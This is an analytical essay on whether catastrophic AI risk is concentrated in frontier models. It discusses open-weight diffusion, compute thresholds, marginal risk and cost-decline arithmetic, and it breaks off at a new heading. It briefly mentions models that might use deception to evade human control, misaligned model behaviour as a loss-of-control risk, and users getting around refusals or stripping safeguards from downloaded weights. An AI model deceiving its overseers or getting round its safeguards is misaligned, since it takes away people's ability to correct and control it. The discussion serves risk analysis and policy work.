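# Whether catastrophic AI risk is concentrated at the capability frontier

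## The question and the terms it needs

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of critical systems or a permanent loss of human control. Much of the effort to limit it focuses on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at a given date. Only a few companies build them. Researchers and lawmakers disagree about whether the risk is concentrated in those models. Older, cheaper, modified or specialised systems might also be able to cause a catastrophe, and if they can, close control of the leading developers would not address all of the risk.

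Two decisions from 2026 show why the question is hard to settle. In April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), was that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to a small group of partners, for defensive work only. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Anthropic tested both models on building complete attacks against the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, as Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

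On that one test, then, Anthropic's restraint gained less than five months. That time had some value. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the restricted programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar capabilities.

### The argument for watching a few developers

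The case for concentrating on the leading companies comes down to a short argument:

1. An AI catastrophe needs a system above some level of capability.
2. Only a few developers have such systems.
3. Governments, or the developers themselves, can make those developers careful.
4. So the risk is bounded.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper on how much risk developers should accept, makes a similar claim. It says the dangers "could largely stem from a small number of high-stakes development and deployment decisions", such as whether to begin a large training run or release a finished model. The paper presents this only as a possibility and does not claim that other systems pose no danger.

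The connection between the argument's first two premises is weak, because the first refers to a fixed "level of capability" while "only a few developers" in the second is true only as of a particular date. Both premises can be true in April and the second false by September if another developer reaches that level, even if none of the original few has been careless.

People who hold that catastrophe requires frontier models accept all three premises, at least as a description of the present. Others think danger begins at an absolute threshold, a fixed level of ability that doesn't depend on how a system ranks against others. They accept that a catastrophe needs a capable system but deny that such systems will remain few, because cheaper models reach the same level after a lag. People who put wide deployment ahead of high capability reject the first premise. They think systems of middling ability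 could cause a catastrophe if enough people and institutions ran them or came to depend on them.

The remaining position, that defences and practical obstacles decide the outcome, is harder to classify. Its holders can grant that some level of capability is necessary. But they think that level depends on more than the model, since it rises whenever defenders patch their software or an attacker lacks materials, money or practical skill. They mainly reject the step to the conclusion, because they see careful developers as one of several limits on the risk, and perhaps not the decisive one.

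### Why the frontier moves

"Frontier" describes a model's rank relative to other models, so a model can lose the label without changing. Koessler and colleagues use the British government's definition, which covers general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The earlier wording was "today's most advanced models", and they point out that removing "today's" makes the frontier shift as models improve. Their examples in 2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, none of which would be on such a list now.

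Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole cycle in a few months. Anthropic released it in February 2026 as its most capable model. By April Anthropic was calling it "our previous frontier model" in its document on Mythos Preview. In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, also as a free download. The British government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, and about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. Opus 4.6 still had every ability it had in February, so if it was dangerous then, it was equally dangerous in June, unless potential targets had become harder to attack. And by June anyone could run a model comparable to it on narrow hacking tasks.

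The length of the lag depends on the ability measured. In AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on hacking. Staff at AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of a model from December 2025, but found it well below Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test they had written.

The term "frontier" is also used loosely. Fasano and colleagues contrast GLM-5.3 with "other frontier models", which places it among them. But NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. If GLM-5.3 is a frontier model, the claim that a catastrophe requires a frontier model can still be true, but the reassuring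 conclusion fails because anyone with enough hardware can now run one.

Lawmakers need a threshold that is easier to determine than a model's rank, and they have mostly based it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion. California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts any later training that the developer adds. Koessler and colleagues regard training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, but good for a first sorting of models because developers can measure it early. One advantage of a compute threshold over a rank is that an old model stays above it when a better one comes out. However, California's officials must advise every year on whether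 to update the definition so that it still fits models at the frontier, so the legal definition may also change.

### What people can add to a model

A model can change after release, so test scores from its release date don't fully describe it. How much others can change it depends first on access. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), anyone may download, run and modify. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are examples. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explained that users can remove the safety controls, adapt the model to a particular job and run it without a commercial provider. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and that the company conceded it would have no control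 over how people changed or used the model after publication. A company that keeps its weights to itself can still ban accounts or tighten filters later, but it cannot reverse a decision to publish them.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually at a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved its hacking ability by training it longer on more varied practice tasks, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Z.ai did this on a large scale as the model's developer, but anyone who has a model's weights can do similar training on a smaller scale.

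A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks on its work. The Chinese security firm 360 claimed in June 2026 that its Tulongfeng system matched Mythos at finding software flaws by combining AI models with security data and automated tools. Nobody outside the firm has verified this. The claim matters because a scaffold that effective would let a weaker model do the work of a stronger one.

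*Inference compute* is the computation spent using a model rather than training it. More of it generally means more attempts or longer reasoning. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, an increase of about a quarter. Mythos 5, a later restricted model from Anthropic, went from 181 to 247, an increase of more than a third. These are Z.ai's own figures, and two models on one test are weak evidence, but the extra hours did not help the weaker model catch up in this test.

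*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. For some of its weapons tests on Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, because a refusal would not have shown what the model knew. Poor elicitation gives a falsely low score. The error is worse with open-weight models, because people who mean harm have as long as they like to fine-tune them, build scaffolds and try again.

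### How much danger a model adds

Testers need a way to relate what a model can do to how much it increases risk. *Uplift* is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with their chance using the tools they already had. Koessler and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company that releases a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions.

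*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what other available means already make possible. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds almost none. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, limits its members' special safety frameworks to risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

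It is hard to decide which existing tools to include in the baseline. Suppose ten developers release equally capable hacking models one after another. Against a baseline fixed before the first release, all ten are equally dangerous. If the baseline includes every model already released, the first adds a great deal of risk and the other nine appear harmless. The Forum sees a problem with each method. A moving baseline invites a gradual escalation that the Forum calls "risk creep", while a fixed one may hold back careful developers as careless ones carry on. California's SB 53 is closer to the fixed baseline. It excuses information that the public could get in substantially similar form elsewhere, but only from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer cannot defend its model by showing that GLM-5.3 provides the same information.

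An *absolute threshold* is a fixed level of capability, defined without reference to other models. Meta's framework, for instance, treats "PhD level proficiency in biology" as a capability that could enable a biological attack. Whether a model has reached that level doesn't change when a rival releases a better one. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on such thresholds, because capability tracks risk better than compute does and direct estimates of risk are still unreliable.

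### Misuse, loss of control and the size of the harm

Much apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions, such as one about misuse and another about loss of control. *Misuse* is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps cause. *Loss of control* is harm from a system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it, in a way they cannot stop. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorts risks partly by whether anyone intends the harm, and divides loss of control into sudden and gradual forms. Anthropic also rates misuse and loss of control separately. For Mythos Preview, it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from the model's own misaligned behaviour very low, though higher than for earlier models.

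The four-step argument could hold for one kind of risk, misuse or loss of control, and fail for the other. In misuse, a person supplies the intention and often does much of the work, so the system only has to provide what that person lacks. In loss of control, the system would have to succeed without willing human help while people tried to stop it, which seems to require more capability, at least when the loss is sudden. So evidence that a downloadable model can help a hacker does not show that it could escape anyone's control.

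The other confusion is between serious harm and catastrophe. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and in the same document concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low". It added that its policy on catastrophic risk had not required the decision. These positions are consistent if the company feared damaging cyberattacks that would fall short of a catastrophe. GLM-5.3's test results are good evidence that an ability worrying enough to make a company withhold a model has spread beyond the few. They don't establish whether an ability to cause a catastrophe has spread, which also depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

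Published thresholds for catastrophe vary widely. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to the statutory text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The casualty figure changed during drafting, as an earlier California Assembly analysis of the bill put it at 100 people. Britain's National Risk Register uses "catastrophic" for more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. FEMA, the US emergency agency, gives no number and refers to "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption. Chin gives the example of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats *existential risk*, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk.

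Several million is tens of thousands of times California's figure. Two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether older models can cause a catastrophe, if one is thinking of a poisoning that kills sixty people and the other of a pandemic. With a lower threshold for catastrophe, more systems could plausibly reach it, and the case that only frontier models matter is weaker.

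SB 53 also narrows the term in two ways beyond its numerical thresholds. A cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight, so a billion-dollar attack that a criminal closely directed with a model's help would seem not to count. The incident must also involve a frontier model as the law defines one, so an incident involving a smaller model would not meet the statute's definition of "catastrophic risk", however many people it helped to kill. The legislature recognized this gap, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may be needed then.

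## The case that catastrophe requires frontier models

Proposals for AI law often single out the most advanced systems. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this as one of the few concrete ideas on which people in industry and government have mostly agreed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, records the Labour Party's promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". American officials have considered a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. Under the design discussed in Lawfare, every frontier developer would have to follow those rules.

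Either of two claims, one much stronger than the other, could support a focus on frontier models. The strong claim is that only frontier models can ever be catastrophic. If so, careful behaviour by the leading developers limits the risk permanently. The weak claim is that, at any given time, most of the new risk comes from the frontier. This allows for a dangerous ability to appear later in a cheap model that anyone can download. The main published arguments support at most the weak claim.

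### Three problems with the most capable models

The fullest statement of the case is still an early paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were concerned with foundation models, which learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks. They thought that no model then in use posed severe risks to public safety, but that the next generation might, for instance by letting a non-expert make a new biological weapon or by using deception to evade human control.

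The first of three problems Anderljung and colleagues described is that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data and computation, but some skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. Some researchers call these jumps an illusion produced by all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

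The second problem is deployment safety. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Developers often can't tell which requests are harmful, because the same writing skill is useful to both advertisers and propagandists. The third problem is proliferation. Building a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. Models also spread through open release, theft and imitation.

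The problems are worse in combination. A company may release a model without knowing it has a dangerous ability, fail to stop people misusing it, and then be unable to recall it. Rules that apply only where people use AI, such as in hospitals or police forces, would come too late and miss criminals altogether. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that oversight has to begin while a company is developing the model.

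"Frontier AI Regulation" defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Because this definition depends on danger and not on rank, the claim that catastrophe requires frontier models is close to a tautology, at least for general-purpose models. An old model that turned out to be capable of catastrophe would count as a frontier model, even if many rivals had overtaken it. The paper anticipates something like this when it says that regulators might later identify training runs likely to produce dangerous abilities without matching the best models of the day. Some of its authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad abilities.

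*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term even more broadly, to include specialised models and agents built on them. Whether a system counts also depends on its tools and permissions. A definition this broad makes it easy to maintain that only frontier AI is catastrophic, but the frontier may no longer be limited to a handful of companies. If "frontier" has its ordinary meaning of at or near the top in capability on a given date, the strong claim is substantive, but the 2023 paper doesn't defend it.

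### New abilities usually appear at the top first

The most direct argument for the weak claim is that new and world-changing abilities are most likely to emerge first at the frontier, where society is least prepared for them. Ball (2025) makes this argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* predicts only that such abilities will "often" emerge there first, given how the industry is organised. OpenAI's safety policy reflects a similar idea. Its highest danger level, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers abilities that create a qualitatively new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

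The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems, provides good evidence that dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by the time of the report they completed half. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could finish hacking tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. Models first outperformed biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions in 2024, and late that year they began to write laboratory protocols that graders judged feasible. Each of these capabilities first appeared in a new generation of models.

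However, the institute looks mainly at leading language models, and its graphs track the best score so far, so it could easily miss an ability that first appeared elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues cite one such case. Researchers set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it proposed over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A list of candidates is far from a weapon, but the example shows that a worrying ability can appear in a specialised system that nobody would call a frontier model. They leave narrow systems to other laws, partly because they think a developer who builds one for a harmful purpose is easier to hold liable. That is a reason to regulate narrow systems separately, and it implies that some of the danger lies outside frontier models.

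The most capable system can also be one built on an older model. The UK AI Security Institute found that, historically, even the newest and strongest models with a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent on a public test of software engineering. The gap has narrowed in the most recent results. Before it narrowed, someone waiting for a new model to reach a given capability level would have recognized that level later than someone tracking the agents people built with older models.

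Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, identify another exception. OpenAI's small model o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less computation than the usual legal thresholds. They propose applying the rules to large developers and covering everything those developers do. With that change, the argument about order still holds fairly well, because o1-mini also came from a leading company. New capabilities would still tend to appear first at a few firms, though not necessarily in their largest models.

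### Only a few companies can afford to lead

The second argument is about cost. *From Turing to Tomorrow* calculates that the computation behind the most capable models grew 786-million-fold between 2010 and May 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American firms build them. A group this small is much easier to supervise than a whole industry. Ball calls these firms "relatively legible to the law", meaning that a government could follow their work without first hiring many experts.

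This seems right about who reaches a capability first, though the five to ten firms are counted within one country and so exclude Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3. But the cost of reaching a capability first is a poor guide to the cost of reaching it second. Anderljung and colleagues collected examples. In 2023 Meta gave researchers restricted access to a language model called LLaMA, and within a week users had posted its weights on several websites. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Outside researchers took longer, about two years, to reproduce DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 and publish the result. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that other developers generally match or improve on a new result within one to two years.

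The 2023 paper states that its proposals rest partly on the assumption that advanced models are expensive. If millions of people could build a dangerous model, it argues, more effort should go into regulating use and protecting against dangerous uses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which Anderljung also co-wrote, warns that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply. It recommends that society also prepare for the spread. Because training costs for any given ability keep falling, the second argument shows that the few leaders have a head start of uncertain length, but not that they will remain the only ones with that ability.

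### A narrow rule spares everyone else

The third argument is about the burden of regulation. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a rule for the most expensive models automatically exempts smaller developers. Caputo (2025) similarly argues that the burden should fall on the big companies best able to bear it, not on users. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer an illustrative threshold of more than $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research and development, which no university laboratory or start-up would come near. They add that governments have little technical expertise and should use it where it matters most.

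This is a sensible reason for a narrow rule, but it is evidence about where the danger lies only if the exempted models are nearly harmless. Anderljung and colleagues supply that premise when they say that small and academic developers "will likely contribute very little to overall risk". They had in mind a blanket exemption for models trained with less than, say, 10^26 FLOP, an amount of computation then estimated to cost nearly $100 million or more. The premise was plausible in 2023, because they thought that even the best models were not yet severely dangerous. It becomes less plausible once a leading model reaches a dangerous level and others start to catch up.

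The exemption's threshold must either stay fixed or move, and both options have drawbacks. Ball notes that a fixed threshold covers more models as the technology improves, and eventually catches small firms that can't afford to comply. Lawmakers can avoid that by raising the threshold as the frontier advances, but then they exempt models whose abilities worried them a year or two before. A threshold based on spending has a similar problem, because a firm that spends far less than $1 billion may still reproduce last year's dangerous ability.

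Combinations of models also complicate the exemption. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less computation to train. They also imagine a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge paired with a much weaker model that has it, where each might pass inspection alone. Their rule would cover both models if one large company owned them, but not if a small firm downloaded and combined them.

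### The track record of older models

None of the arguments so far gives a positive reason to think that an old model is safe. The track-record argument tries to:

1. A model has been in wide use for a year or more.
2. No catastrophe has come of it.
3. If the model could bring one about, there would probably have been a catastrophe, or at least clear warning signs, by now.
4. So the model probably can't, and models weaker than it probably can't either.

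People who make this argument mostly rely on parts of it. Anderljung and colleagues discuss models for which testing finds no severe risk but leaves real doubt. They suggest monitoring such a model carefully for perhaps 12 months, after which regulators could classify it as posing "no severe risk" if no clear evidence to the contrary had emerged. Google's framework also includes a version of the argument. As quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, it allows the company to adjust security levels for a model that is not meaningfully different from widely available ones "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", so the clean record of older models helps justify lighter protection for a new one.

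The argument has some force. Millions of people try things with a popular model that no test team would think of, and if it gave every user a workable plan for mass murder, somebody would probably have noticed. But the argument depends mostly on its third step, and catastrophes are rare even where they are possible. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can cause a catastrophe, and a 5% chance each year that it will if it can. A year without one should lower the 10% only to about 9.5%, and five such years to about 8%. If the yearly chance were 90%, a single year without one would lower the 10% to roughly 1%. A clean record is therefore much better evidence against frequent harms than against the rare and enormous ones at issue here.

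The third step also assumes that people have already drawn out everything the model can do, which past experience contradicts. Users found that asking a language model to reason step by step greatly improved its answers, something the model could have done from the start. Years after the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, a user discovered that a single odd string of letters made it malfunction. Company testing is not thorough enough to find everything a model can do. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared twelve developers' safety policies in December 2025 and found that only seven committed to fully eliciting their models' capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute, whose main work is such testing, acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

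A group planning a serious attack also needs time to realise that a model could help, learn to use it well and obtain whatever else the plan requires. Twelve months without an attack may show only that nobody has finished preparing one. And a model is usually most popular when it is new, so its later years can be uneventful simply because ambitious users have moved to a better one.

Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on her tools. When an old model is given a new scaffold, its record no longer describes the system in use. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner says her own strategy could fail if new techniques suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. To deal with such changes, the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues proposed repeating a light risk assessment of released models about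 every three months and keeping the power to withdraw them at short notice. This works only for models whose weights the company has kept private.

Safeguards also make the record harder to interpret. Hosted models run with filters, monitoring and account bans, so a hosted model's clean record is weak evidence that a copy without those safeguards would be safe.

The last part of step 4, which extends the verdict to weaker models, is vulnerable because a model can seem weaker than it is. Anderljung and colleagues considered regulating only models expected to exceed the best model known to be safe. They liked that this threshold would rise automatically as regulators learned more, but noted that a model trained with less computation and less data can still be superior if its algorithm or data is better. "Weaker" therefore has to mean weaker at the dangerous task. GLM-5.3 shares its base model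 with GLM-5.2 and is considerably better at hacking, so even a long and spotless record for GLM-5.2 would have been little evidence about the safety of GLM-5.3.

The track-record argument can justify giving less attention to a model that has been well tested, widely used and little changed since, but it can't support the strong claim, which is true only if every model behind the frontier stays harmless no matter what people later add to it.

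### Early warning and the use of the lag

The weak claim survives most of these objections because it is compatible with later spread. One company might reach a dangerous ability in January and ten others by December, with some of them publishing their weights. In January, the frontier would be the only source of the ability. By the following year, most people who had it would have got it elsewhere, while the frontier might be producing some newer danger. Watching only the leaders would be the right way to look for new dangers at both times, but by the following year it would miss most of the accumulated risk.

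Even the weak claim is better supported for new abilities than for new risk. If the first company to develop an ability restricts access and guards its weights, the ability may add little risk at first. The larger increase could come when another developer releases an equivalent model that people can run without safeguards. Defenders of the focus on frontier models can reply that imitators depend on the leading developers, as the Stanford team did when it trained on answers from an OpenAI model, so the risk still originates at the frontier. That may well be true, but it is a better argument for slowing the leading developers down than for relying on their precautions to contain the abilities they create.

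The weak claim best supports early warning. Ball says that watching the frontier gives the state a "preview" of abilities that many more people, including malicious ones, will soon have. He aims for "a modicum of order" and does not expect control over all AI development. Ball and Ramakrishnan think one of the main tasks of frontier regulation, and arguably the main one for now, is to help policymakers and the public learn how large the risks are.

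Toner explains that the frontier gives advance notice of dangerous capabilities but doesn't keep them from spreading. Some policies are concerned with the frontier itself, such as measuring how fast the best systems are improving, and for those it makes sense to follow the few largest projects. Others try to restrict a fixed capability, such as a novice's ability to attack a power grid. This gets harder every year as the capability becomes cheaper, and Toner thinks misuse for biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure belongs in this group. She therefore rejects indefinite nonproliferation as a strategy against misuse, though she accepts most of the reasoning about danger that leads people to it.

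Her alternative treats the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer helps only if people act during it. They might, for example, help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders, or stockpile protective equipment. Anthropic used the time to run a restricted programme for Mythos Preview. If it had only withheld the model, the flaws that its partners found would have remained.

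Delaying the spread or recognising a danger sooner can lengthen the buffer. In Toner's view, tests had already made it clear enough that models would be able to help novices make known pathogens, so work on defences should have begun at once. But she does not promise that there will be enough time. The UK AI Security Institute, relying on outside data, put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. Eight months is long enough for a software company to fix many flaws, but hardly long enough for a country to develop a universal flu vaccine, another of Toner's examples.

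Toner limits the argument to misuse. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against loss of control.

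## The case that danger is an absolute level which cheaper models later reach

Some people think danger begins at a certain level of ability, whichever model has it. If a leading model is dangerous because it can help a novice make a pathogen, then a cheap model that gives the same help three years later is just as dangerous, and far more people can get it. On this view, careful behaviour by the leading developers only delays the danger, so the length of the delay matters a lot.

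### Why leaders reach a danger first and others follow

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models this process, starting with the money a developer spends on training. Over time, hardware prices fall, so the same money buys more operations, and algorithms improve, so those operations produce more performance. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

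Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of this improvement. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developers who were already ahead also improve.

They illustrate this with a large AI company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a constant budget. "Capability X" appears once a model's performance passes a certain point, which at first nobody can afford to reach. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches it, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company's models are far better, and it may have discovered a "Capability Y" that nobody else can yet afford.

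The developers that spend the most should therefore usually be the first to find a danger, even without looking for it, because only they can afford the performance at which it appears. Pilz and colleagues allow for exceptions among specialised models that need little computation.

Leaders can lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has almost nothing left to gain and others catch up. More often, leaders have extended their advantage by spending more. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. But this spending doesn't stop a given capability from getting cheaper, so more people can reach the level at which the danger begins even as the leaders' advantage grows.

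### How long a smaller developer has to wait

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves without committing themselves to a rate, but a rough calculation is simple. Suppose an ability first costs C dollars and the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C divided by g to the power t. A developer with a budget of B can afford it after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the first model with the ability cost $500 million. The table gives the wait for a developer with $5 million and for one with $50,000.

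| Annual fall in cost | Wait with $5 million | Wait with $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Researchers have defended every rate in the table. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper on models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls that paper the canonical work on the subject. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold.

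The sixfold rate is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Ho and colleagues estimated how much extra computation helps by itself by comparing models within three families of Meta's LLaMA, since the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods.

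Ho and colleagues' range for the annual fall in cost runs from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50, mostly because the estimates for the three model families differ. LLaMA 2 implies a fourfold annual fall and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold one, a difference they could not explain. At a factor of 1, the ability never gets cheaper and the $5 million developer never catches up, while at 50 the developer catches up in 1.2 years.

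An analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied a question closer to the one here, measuring how quickly the lowest amount of training computation used to reach each level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average decline was 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. The analyst forecast a decline of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold. For the $5 million developer, that range implies a wait of anywhere from about ten months to more than six and a half years.

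The highest figures may be too high, because developers increasingly tune models to the tests that researchers use to compare them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a small developer would need the data as well as the published method, and might have to wait longer than the table indicates.

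### What the formula leaves out

These rates are for computation, but the formula uses money. Hardware also gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combined with the threefold rate, that reduces the wait from 4.2 years to 3.4.

Other omissions make the formula understate how hard it is for followers to catch up. It covers one successful training run and ignores salaries, experiments and failures. It also assumes that everyone learns new methods at once. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that new methods now spread mainly through employees changing companies, leaks and independent discovery.

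The omissions on the other side probably matter more. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and so gets some of the benefit of computation that somebody else paid for. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason. Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads weights that a developer has published, pays nothing for the model's training.

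When model weights are free to download, a poor developer has to wait only until the richest developer willing to publish catches up. At the sixfold rate, a company that can spend $250 million matches the $500 million model in less than five months. If it then releases the weights, the developer with $5 million can use the model without waiting 2.6 years, and so can anyone else with the hardware to run it. The lag of four to seven months that testers found for GLM-5.2 on hacking fits this explanation better than it fits the table.

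### Three meanings of "dangerous"

A model can be dangerous because it is above a fixed level of ability, because it is ahead of the people defending against it, or because it can do more harm than anything already available.

Suppose a company releases a model in March that lets an unskilled person break into the control systems of most water suppliers. Another developer published an equally capable model in January, and the suppliers need until the end of next year to repair their software. The March model is above any fixed threshold for helping novices attack infrastructure and well ahead of the defenders, but it is no more dangerous than the January model. Two years later, the suppliers have finished their repairs, and the unchanged March model is still above the fixed threshold but no longer ahead of the defenders.

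People who use different meanings will give the company different advice in March. Someone who uses a fixed threshold would want strong safeguards on the model. Someone who compares it with the January model might say safeguards would achieve little. Someone who thinks mainly about the defenders would ask whether the repairs can go faster, since the suppliers are exposed whatever the company decides.

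The argument about falling costs is simplest if the dangerous level of capability is fixed, because attackers can come to afford that level only if it doesn't move. Company safety policies mostly start with a fixed level too. In December 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology applies to a model that gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with "tools available in 2021". Because that date is fixed, a rival's release cannot make OpenAI's model count as less capable. Google similarly compares its models with a world without generative AI.

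A fixed threshold can delay a developer's work and increase its compute use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI kept many Astra training and evaluation jobs on hold until they met stricter security rules, and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. It estimated that its monitoring used extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

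Meta's policy comes closer to comparing a model with what is already available. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this test gives an odd result when two developers release equally capable models. Neither model meets the threshold, because an attacker could use the other one, even if the attack would be impossible without at least one of them. It is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

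### When a competitor has already released a comparable model

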